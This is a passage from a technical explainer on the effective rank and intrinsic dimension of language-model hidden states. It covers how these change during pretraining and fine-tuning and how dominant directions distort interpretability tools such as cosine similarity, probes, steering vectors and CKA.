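The untrained models don't isolate attention either, because they also contain random MLP blocks. Everett's second matrix keeps the layers' average outputs from lining up only if each layer has its own random weights. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so its MLP blocks may push all the tokens in the same direction at every step, which could partly explain why the untrained version collapses so quickly. Repeating the test once without attention and once without MLP blocks would show how much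 each contributes.

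## How do pretraining and fine-tuning change effective rank?

The GPT-2 and ALBERT experiments compare a random network with a finished one, so they don't show how effective rank changes during training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from many points during this stage. Across these checkpoints, effective rank falls, rises and then falls again. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, can raise or lower it.

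### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues measured effective rank at checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens from the FineWeb collection, took the final-layer state of each text's last token, and computed effective rank from the squared singular values.

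Effective rank first collapses while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, is still increasing from its low starting value. It then grows two- to threefold, and later shrinks again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions. The loss falls almost steadily throughout, so the loss alone does not reveal these changes. The same sequence appears in intermediate layers. In OLMo-2 7B, a further expansion and compression may follow these three phases late in training.

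Early in training, the models also generate very repetitive text. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B continues one descriptive sentence by repeating the word "dark" over and over. We would expect this if different texts led to nearly the same state, but a barely trained model would generate poor text anyway.

### What the models learn in each phase

To find out what the expansion does, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. They computed the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models gave to answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. About 72% of the matched endings were no longer than four tokens, so the correlation mostly reflects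 how well Pythia had learned short phrases.

Accuracy on the science questions in SciQ improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the correlation stopped rising, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues think the models were then learning to use longer stretches of context. TriviaQA accuracy may also have improved later because trivia answers are often rare names, which a model needs more training to learn.

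Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at −0.64 to −0.89 in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and at −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising, so the sign depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Successive checkpoints of one training run also aren't independent, so the reported p-values are too small. The falling learning rate late in training could also contribute to the compression. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

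### A toy model of the three phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a model simple enough to analyse. Each example has a feature vector with $d$ coordinates, a linear map turns this vector into a score for each of $|V|$ tokens, and training minimises the usual next-token loss. The sequence appears only if some tokens are more frequent than others and $d$ is smaller than $|V|$, so that the tokens can't all have their own direction. Language models meet both conditions. When either condition was removed, the features only spread out and then levelled off.

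In the simulation, frequent tokens separate first. Their features and output vectors then grow, which makes the predictions for these tokens more confident and raises effective rank. Rare tokens separate later, when no unused directions remain. The model therefore encodes them along directions it already uses, mainly the strongest one, which lowers effective rank.

The accompanying theory describes how fast each direction grows. Let $F$ contain one feature vector per row, $W$ one output vector per column, and $A$ the prediction errors: the predicted probability of each token, minus 1 if the token is correct. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

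$$\dot F = -\eta\, A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta\, F^\top A .$$

The matrices $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ change by the same amount, so if they are equal at the start, they stay equal. $F$ and $W$ then share their singular values $\sigma_i$ and their directions in feature space, and

$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i , \qquad g_i = u_i^\top A\, v_i .$$

Here $u_i$ gives the examples' positions along direction $i$, and $v_i$ gives the tokens' positions. If strengthening the direction would correct many errors, $-g_i$ is large.

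Li and colleagues conclude that dominant directions are more likely to take up new information, because growth is proportional to $\sigma_i$. But proportional growth alone doesn't lower effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both double, the larger one still accounts for 80% of the sum of squares. For the spectrum to concentrate, the strong direction must also have the larger $-g_i$, which the theorem doesn't establish. The compression is therefore a simulation result that the theorem only partly explains.

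The analysis also assumes that each example's feature vector can move independently. In a real language model, an update for one text changes the hidden states of others, and many nonlinear layers lie between the input and the last hidden state.

### Does a collapse announce a new skill?

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) examines how effective rank changes before a model learns a particular task. Billa trained six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The five easier tasks were copying, reversing, comparing, sorting and finding the parity of a string of bits. The three harder ones were addition, modular arithmetic (finding remainders) and multiplication. For each task, Billa computed effective rank from the unsquared singular values of hidden states from 200 examples. Billa counted a task as learned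 once the model's accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

Effective rank dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task and then recovered. The deepest layers collapsed most in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa measured layer by layer. These are the lowest values for modular arithmetic:

| Layers in the model | Effective rank, first layer | Effective rank, last layer |
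|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

After a model learned the task, the representations in its middle layers became more varied, while those in the last layer stayed compressed. Billa suggests that deep layers change first because they are closest to the loss and receive the strongest gradients.

The effective rank for modular arithmetic reaches a low of about 2 at every model size. Billa connects this with earlier evidence that networks represent remainders as positions on a circle, which spans two directions. That connection is doubtful because the models reached this low thousands of steps before they could do the harder problems.

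These models also raise a problem for the toy model, which expands without collapsing first when there are enough directions for every token to have its own. The transformers have at least 128 coordinates for an alphabet of only 41 characters, yet they still collapse first. Either the early collapse has another cause, or the toy model leaves something out. The two studies use different matrices and formulas, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a collapse.

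For the three hard tasks at medium difficulty, effective rank reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task, at every model size. Billa therefore calls effective rank a precursor of these skills, but it has almost no value as a forecast. Effective rank stops falling within about 1,000 steps for every task, and models took 2,600 to 6,900 steps to acquire the hard ones, so the low point had to come earlier. How far effective rank fell also didn't predict which hard task a model would acquire first.

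Pythia provides a clearer counterexample, because effective rank evidently collapses whether or not the model later learns the task. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, the effective rank of Pythia-2.8B was lowest at step 32, while its accuracy was 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Effective rank collapsed almost identically in Pythia-410M at the same step, but that model's accuracy never passed 28% and later dropped to 4%.

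Billa also found that linear classifiers could read the correct output tokens from hidden states before the models could do the tasks. Just before the smallest model learned two-digit addition, the classifier got 75% of single tokens right, while the model got 43% of whole answers right. If each digit has an independent 75% chance of being right, a three-digit answer is entirely right 42% of the time, so the classifier may not have found anything the model couldn't already use. The evidence is stronger for copying five tokens, where the classifier's 81% per token would give 35% for whole answers by the same calculation, but the model got none right.

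The Pythia results support the late compression that Li and colleagues describe. On text from the Pile, Pythia-2.8B's effective rank fell from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000. Effective rank can't exceed the number of rows in the matrix, and the sample had only 200 sequences, so the matrix must have included several tokens from each. The compression therefore doesn't depend on using only last tokens or on squaring the singular values.

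Billa also reports that ordering seven sets of prompts by effective rank gave almost the same order in Pythia-160M as in Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints, and suggests that small models could be used to predict what happens in large ones. But the one exception was step 32, which means the two models already agreed at step 0, before any training, so much of the agreement must come from the prompts.

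Billa tried to test causation by freezing one layer of the two-layer model for the first 1,000 steps, but concludes that the test gives no reliable causal evidence. Freezing the output layer delayed learning of three-digit addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to 11,500. With a different random seed, freezing either layer caused a delay. In the main experiment, a model of the same size learned the task at step 7,500 with nothing frozen, so the variation between runs is about as large as the effects. Freezing a layer also changes much more than its effective rank.

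### Three kinds of post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Tülu 3.1 8B, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, went through three common methods in this order:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which people preferred one. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.
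- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** has the model write its own answers, checks them automatically, for instance against the solution to a maths problem, and makes rewarded answers more likely.

Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning expands the representation because the model memorises individual instructions, and they link this expansion to worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

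For DPO they point to the form of its loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log s\bigl(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained model and a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. This has the same form as a contrastive loss with one positive and one negative example. In image models, such losses tend to make representations more complex. The comparison is plausible, but DPO contrasts the probabilities of responses, not their hidden states.

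All three stages come from one model trained in a fixed order, with different data at each stage, so the results can't separate the effect of a method from the effects of its data and of the training before it.

### More correct answers, fewer kinds of answer

Li and colleagues connect the fall in effective rank under RLVR with a loss of variety in the model's answers. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $N$ samples are correct, the estimate for one problem is

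$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which they averaged over problems with $N = 512$. On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from. At pass@256, it did worse than both the DPO model and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint.

This reversal can happen without a change in the dimension of the hidden states. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. It then solves 15% of problems within 16 attempts (pass@16) and 92% within 256 (pass@256). If training raises the chance to 60% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, both scores become 50%, so pass@16 rises and pass@256 falls.

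Effective rank and pass@256 may both fall because training concentrates probability on fewer solutions. But Li and colleagues measured effective rank on web text and pass@k on maths problems, so even the link between the two is indirect. A better test would measure the effective rank of the model's hidden states as it writes solutions, then check whether keeping that rank high preserves pass@256.

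### Do fine-tuned models have a higher dimension than prompted ones?

In-context learning is an alternative to fine-tuning that puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Two studies from 2024 compared the intrinsic dimension of last-token states under both methods and reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The GRIDE estimate of intrinsic dimension peaked around layer 16 of 32, at 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples, and 21 after fine-tuning.

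*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets, then used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension on 5,000 other prompts per dataset. When the original models were given at least five examples in the prompt, their estimated dimension was higher at every layer than that of the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' estimates stayed close to those for the original models without examples. Fine-tuning still gave the best accuracy. On MMLU, average accuracy was 44.9% without examples, 52.4% with five and 54.2% after fine-tuning.

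Both studies include Llama-3-8B on MMLU, so their disagreement might come from the examples in the prompts rather than from the model or the benchmark. Doimo and colleagues used MMLU's five standard examples for each subject, so all their five-example prompts on a subject contain the same examples, possibly in a different order. Janapati and Ji drew the examples for each prompt at random from a pool of 1,000. Two of their prompts would rarely contain the same set, which gives the last-token states an extra way to vary. This would raise the dimension under in-context learning but leave the fine-tuned model's dimension unchanged, since its prompts contained no examples.

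Repeating the experiment with the same five examples in every prompt would test this explanation. Janapati and Ji ran a version in which no two prompts shared an example, to check whether repeated examples were the reason the estimated dimension stopped rising after about 5 to 10 examples. The estimated dimension levelled off in this version too.

The measurements also differ in neighbourhood scale and in where the states are taken from. GRIDE compared the distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours, while TwoNN uses the first two. Doimo and colleagues took the normalised copies of the states that enter each block, whereas Janapati and Ji describe using the hidden states at each layer. Normalisation can change both the distances between points and which points are neighbours.

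The two studies disagree less about what fine-tuning does over time. Janapati and Ji limited the comparison to four passes through the training data because the models tended to overfit after that. In separate runs with 15 passes, the estimated dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, especially in the later layers. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, it rose throughout.

| | Measure | Text | Layers | Effect of supervised fine-tuning |
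|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank from squares | Web text | Last | Rises |
| Doimo and colleagues | GRIDE | MMLU questions | Peak in the middle | Rises from 14 to 21 |
| Janapati and Ji | TwoNN | Eight task datasets | All | Little change after 4 passes, usually a rise by 15 |

Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that the power-law exponent $\alpha$ of the spectrum rises gradually with fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues found that it fell. A higher $\alpha$ means faster decay and fewer dimensions in use. The range of the fit and the training data could each contribute to the difference. Tülu's instructions cover many kinds of request, while fine-tuning on one narrow task may leave only a few differences that affect the output.

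There is fair evidence that supervised fine-tuning often raises dimensionality, but not that it always does. A higher dimension isn't a reliable sign of a better model. Janapati and Ji saw validation accuracy rise sharply in some runs while the estimated dimension dropped.

The dimension also does not capture differences in how the states are arranged. Doimo and colleagues found that when the prompt contained five examples, the states in early layers formed clusters that closely matched the 57 subjects. Llama-3-8B scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning instead sharpened later-layer clusters that corresponded to the answer letters.

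### Retrieval training and a penalty on low dimension

*ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) measured models trained jointly to retrieve documents and write answers, including OneGen and GritLM. For retrieval, a model turns the question and each document into single vectors and ranks the documents by their similarity to the question. In the deeper layers, the token states within a text generally had a lower effective rank and were more alike than in the models' original versions. The pattern appeared with Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as base models.

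Ko and colleagues argue that this loss of dimensions harms retrieval, but joint training can also do harm through conflicting gradients. When they trained both jobs with shared weights, the two gradients conflicted in 84% of the first 500 updates. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several documents, 13.0% of answers were exactly correct, compared with 56.1% when they trained the two jobs separately. The lower effective rank could be a side effect of the gradient conflict.

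Their own retrieval model includes something closer to a causal test. They rescaled the token states of each text to length 1, computed the matrix $G$ of cosine similarities between all $n$ tokens, and added a penalty for the last four layers,

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\|G-I\|_F^2 .$$

Ko and colleagues describe this as discouraging similar token directions, but it is also an exact penalty on low dimension. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ are the squared singular values of the rescaled token matrix, and they add up to $n$. Therefore

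$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{n^2}-\frac1n=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}-\frac1n ,$$

where PR is the uncentred participation ratio. Lowering the penalty means raising the participation ratio. For 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.19 at a participation ratio of 5 and 0.01 at 50.

They trained the retriever with and without the penalty, using either a standard contrastive loss or their own loss, which compares similarities at different layers. The table gives recall@2, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the top two results. Answering questions in two of the benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, also requires information from several documents.

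| Loss | Penalty | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 61.20 | 57.11 | 39.16 |
| Standard | Yes | 63.60 | 58.16 | 40.08 |
| Layer comparison | No | 65.35 | 59.98 | 40.45 |
| Layer comparison | Yes | 65.98 | 60.80 | 41.86 |

The penalty raised recall@2 by 0.6 to 2.4 points and also improved recall@5 and recall@10 in every case. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, any one of these differences could be chance, but the consistent improvement suggests a small, real benefit.

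This is evidence that penalizing low dimension can improve retrieval. The ablation compares recall but not effective rank, so it doesn't show how much the dimension changed or whether recall improved in proportion. The result also may not carry over to text generation, because the retriever lets every token attend to every other and averages their states into one vector, whereas a language model predicts the next token from the last state. Minimizing the penalty all the way to zero would make even the states of repeated words perpendicular to each other, which is unlikely to help retrieval or generation.

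### The dimension of a weight update

Fine-tuning research also uses "intrinsic dimension" for something that has nothing to do with the spread of hidden states. Janapati and Ji cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), who found that updates within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights are often enough for nearly optimal fine-tuning. Suppose a model has $D$ weights with starting values $\theta_0$. We can restrict training to

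$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz ,$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix with $D$ rows and $k$ columns, and only the $k$ numbers in $z$ can change. The intrinsic dimension in this sense is the smallest $k$ that still gives nearly the full benefit of fine-tuning. It counts how many independent adjustments the weights need for a given task.

LoRA restricts the update differently, using two thin matrices. Its rank $r$ is the number of columns in one and rows in the other. Janapati and Ji used $r=64$. Llama-2-13B has a width of 5,120, and for a square matrix of that size, $r=64$ means training $64\times(5{,}120+5{,}120)=655{,}360$ numbers instead of about 26.2 million. The LoRA rank also differs from Aghajanyan and colleagues' $k$, since even $r=1$ would leave 10,240 trainable numbers for this matrix.

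Neither number limits how much the dimension of the hidden states can change. Take the earlier example with 100 directions, one of which holds 90% of the squared magnitude. Let $v$ be a unit vector along that direction, and apply the map

$$W(t)=I-t\,vv^\top$$

to every state. Only $t$ is trainable, so $k$ is 1, and the update to the identity matrix also has rank 1. Yet as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the map deletes the dominant direction, and the effective rank from squares rises from 2.19 to 99. Conversely, a rotation can change every entry of a weight matrix and leave the effective rank of its outputs exactly as it was.

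## What does a dominant direction mean for interpretability?

Deleting a dominant direction can raise effective rank from 2 to 99 while leaving a model's predictions almost unchanged. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal states, and many of its standard tools weight each direction by its variance. When one direction dominates, the results from these tools mostly reflect that direction, whether or not it affects the model's predictions.

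### Large directions and useful ones

The ablation by Li and colleagues, in which Pythia-1B lost its ten strongest directions without losing accuracy, covered six models and also tested the top 50 directions. These are the SciQ accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | Intact | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 10 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
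| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

When the top 50 directions were removed from each of the six models, no model's score fell by more than 1.1 percentage points. With only those 50 directions, every model scored 31 to 33%, not far above chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that language understanding needs the entire spectrum, but their ablation doesn't go that far. Fifty directions are only 2.4% of the 2,048 available in Pythia-1B, and the test doesn't tell us how a model would do with its strongest thousand. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* has a more informative test for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It replaces the residual stream with its projection onto the strongest $n$ directions and computes how much of the damage from zeroing the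 whole stream this undoes:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_n}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each $L$ is the next-token loss. Recovering 99% took 96.9% of the directions, or nearly 4,000 out of 4,096. So in that layer, even quite weak directions affect the predictions.

The weight that the output map gives a direction can differ greatly from the direction's strength in the representation. *All Bark and No Bite* tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers of GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa and measuring how much the predicted distribution over tokens changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

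This does not contradict the experiments on massive activations, where zeroing two coordinates ruined LLaMA2-13B's performance. Those experiments zeroed the coordinates at the layer where they first appear, so every later block received the altered state, whereas a coordinate in the final layer affects only the output map. The model also needed the massive activations only as constants, which carry no information about a particular input.

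### Why a concept direction can be small

A concept direction is a direction along which we can read or change a property of the input. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) cites several attempts to find one for truth, including Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements.

A direction can separate true statements from false ones even if it holds little of the variance. In the matrix where one direction holds 90% of the squared magnitude and 99 others hold about 0.1% each, suppose the weak directions each have a variance of about 1. Suppose also that along one of them true statements lie around +1 and false ones around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. A threshold at zero would misclassify fewer than one statement in a million, even though the direction holds only a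 thousandth of the variance. The separation depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread within each group along that direction.

Which directions dominate also depends on the text. In a collection of short statements that differ mainly in whether they are true, truth could well be the first principal component. In ordinary web text, topic, language, style and position also vary, so truth would be less likely to come first. Rare concepts are especially unlikely to dominate, because a feature that appears with strength $a$ in a fraction $q$ of tokens has variance $a^2q(1-q)$. A feature that appears with strength 10 in one of every 10,000 tokens has a variance of only about 0.01.

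There may also be far more concept directions than coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many features along directions that are not exactly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but random directions come close. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64. A standard bound guarantees that at least

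$$e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

unit vectors can fit into $d$ dimensions with every pairwise cosine below $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For $d=4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is about 28,000 vectors, and for $\varepsilon=0.2$ it is more than $10^{17}$.

Superposition makes features interfere with each other. When we read one feature while 50 others of equal strength are active, their random overlaps add an error of about $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 11% of the feature's strength. With 4,096 others active, the error would be as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

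Effective rank therefore can't be used to count features. A layer with an effective rank of 2,000 could represent tens of thousands of them.

### Cosine similarity with one large coordinate

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so we can see how much each coordinate contributes. *All Bark and No Bite* averages these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounts for 99.6% of the mean cosine, which is 0.981. Three coordinates account for 97% of it in GPT-2's last layer.

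The top coordinate in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 0.77 and so a combined length of only about 21. The table shows the cosine for four pairs of vectors with these proportions. The value of 60 in the last row is made up, but the large coordinate does vary between tokens.

| Large coordinate in each vector | Other 767 coordinates | Cosine | Cosine without the large coordinate |
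|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 180 | Identical | 1.000 | 1 |
| 180 and 180 | Unrelated | 0.986 | 0 |
| 180 and 180 | Opposite | 0.972 | −1 |
| 180 and 60 | Identical | 0.975 | 1 |

If the large coordinate stays at 180, it only compresses the scale: all pairs score between 0.97 and 1 but keep their order. The order changes too once that coordinate varies. For example, the vectors in the last row agree in 767 coordinates but score lower than two vectors that share only the large one.

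Removing the top coordinate in XLNet's last layer changes the order of the cosine similarities almost completely. The new cosines explain only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they still explain 23% after three coordinates are removed. The large coordinates often track something trivial, mostly whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the input.

*All Bark and No Bite* tests which corrections bring cosine similarities closer to human ratings of how similar two words are, using 4,577 word pairs and averaging each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences. Standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and helped in nearly every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also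 have unusually high variance. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

After standardisation, later layers match human ratings about as well as middle layers do, or better. Without these corrections, the last layers appear to lose information about word meaning.

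Standardisation works only if the dominant direction lies along a few coordinates. If the variance were concentrated along a diagonal that involves all coordinates equally, each coordinate would have the same standard deviation, and dividing by it would leave the direction just as dominant. Removing principal components would still work.

### When cosine is safe

Parupudi tested whether these problems affect the text encoders people use for search and similarity by comparing cosine with 18 other measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. In ten encoders, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of only 0.001. In the nine more concentrated encoders, the best alternative improved it by 0.055. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but one rank-based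 measure alone improved the correlation by 0.053.

Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components. In the concentrated encoders, the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect is specific to the dominant directions.

In the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions contained useful information. Removal therefore makes sense for raw states from a language model, but not for most encoders already fine-tuned for similarity. Even after the correction, the concentrated encoders stayed well below the correlation of 0.602 that cosine similarity reached in the well-spread ones. The datasets consist of short, mostly English texts, so results may differ for long documents.

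### Plots, probes and steering vectors

A principal component plot shows the two directions with the most variance. In Parupudi's plots, GPT-2's sentence embeddings collapse onto a line, while those of BGE-large, a fine-tuned encoder, fill the plane. The plots leave out every weaker direction, so GPT-2's embeddings may still differ in more than one respect.

A single long vector has an even stronger effect. If the vector for a prompt's first token has length 100 and the other tokens' vectors have length 1, the plot's first axis runs from the first token to all the rest. The others lie within about 2 units of one another on an axis 100 units long, so they look like a single dot. Redoing the plot without the long vector fixes this. To look for a specific concept, it is better to find a direction that separates labelled examples and then plot different examples along it. The examples need to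 be different because, with thousands of coordinates and few examples, some direction will always separate the ones used to find it.

Linear probes are more robust in principle. A probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so training can give a dominant direction no weight and a weak one a large weight. But most probes are trained with a penalty on the squared weights. If normalising the states shrinks a concept's coordinate 30-fold, its weight must be 30 times as large to have the same effect, which makes the penalty on that weight 900 times as large. The probe may then miss a concept that is clearly there. Standardising the inputs and choosing the penalty strength on separate data reduces this risk.

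A simpler probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of two groups. Many steering vectors are calculated the same way. Researchers add these vectors to the hidden states as the model generates text, to push its output towards some property.

In the earlier example with the truth direction, the dominant direction has a standard deviation of about 30. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the two averages will typically differ along the dominant direction by about $30\sqrt{2/100}=4.2$ by chance, even if truth has nothing to do with that direction. The real difference along the truth direction is 2, so the vector from one average to the other points 65° away from the truth direction. Used as a probe, this vector would classify about 51% of new statements correctly.

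Dividing the difference along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, as linear discriminant analysis does, would make the probe nearly perfect again. Steering is meant to reproduce the change between the groups, not detect it, so matched prompts are a better solution there. If each true statement is paired with a false one that is otherwise almost the same, the dominant component should be similar in both and mostly cancel in the difference.

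When there is no contrasting group, only a set of texts with the desired property, their average state includes any offset that all states share. If the offset has length 30 and the concept component is perpendicular to it with length 1, the average points 88° away from the concept. Mean-centring subtracts the average state of general text, which removes the offset and leaves the concept. Mean-centring doesn't help when a direction dominates through its variance.

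### Why many layers can look identical

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by checking whether the same inputs lie close together in both. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}
=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

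Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the squared singular values of the two matrices, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ give the positions of the inputs along the corresponding directions. CKA weights each match between two directions by the product of their squared singular values, so it favours strong directions as heavily as the participation ratio does.

Suppose both layers have the spectrum in which one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, and each input has the same position along that direction in both layers. CKA is then at least 0.9999, whatever the other 99 directions contain. If those 99 directions are unrelated in the two layers and there are 10,000 inputs, removing the shared direction lowers CKA to about 0.01.

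CKA comparisons of all pairs of layers in a network sometimes show a block structure, a long run of layers that look nearly identical. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced it to a few dominant data points. According to the formula, this can happen when one input has a far longer vector than the rest. The top direction then mostly separates that input from all the others, and every layer in which the same input stands out will match.

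Massive activations should have this effect on any matrix that includes first tokens. In LLaMA2-7B they persist from layer 2 to layer 30, so CKA on raw within-prompt matrices would make those layers look alike even if all the other tokens' states changed. Dropping the extreme rows or rescaling every row to the same length fixes this, but centring doesn't. Comparing CKA with and without the extreme rows would show how much of the similarity they cause.

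### Attention outputs and dead features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks hidden states into features researchers can try to interpret. It usually has several times as many features as the state has coordinates but uses only a few for each token. In the TopK version,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d ,$$

the encoder computes a value for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder then adds up the directions of those features to reconstruct the state $x$. Superposition was a motivation for this design, though a good reconstruction doesn't prove the hypothesis.

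*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* connects low dimensionality with the large number of dead features, which it defines as features that are never active in 10 million tokens. The paper measures the effective rank of 10 million vectors at a time, after centring them and without squaring the singular values. Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the number of coordinates, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

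For Llama-3.1-8B, 60% of the dimensions is about 2,500, which is far from a single dominant direction. The paper describes the lower effective rank of attention outputs relative to the residual stream as universal, but its appendix has two exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output on code (2,000 versus 2,410). The same is true of Qwen3-4B on mixed text (990 versus 1,122).

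The low rank partly comes from the last step of the attention block, which multiplies the combined outputs of all heads, $Z$, by a matrix $W^O$. Along a unit direction $e$, the variance of the result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(ZW^Oe)=\|v\|^2\,\operatorname{Var}\!\left(Z\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right),\qquad v=W^Oe .$$

A direction can be weak because the heads vary little along $v$ or because $W^O$ shrinks $v$. Measurements show that $W^O$ compresses the heads' outputs further. The ICML 2026 abstract attributes the low rank to overlap between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that each write to at most 128 dimensions, so they could fill all 4,096 only if no two heads overlapped. Overlap is a plausible cause, but the February 2026 preprint offers it only as an intuitive explanation.

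The table shows the share of dead features in autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Vectors | Effective rank | Dead, $k=32$ | Dead, $k=64$ | Dead, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
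| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
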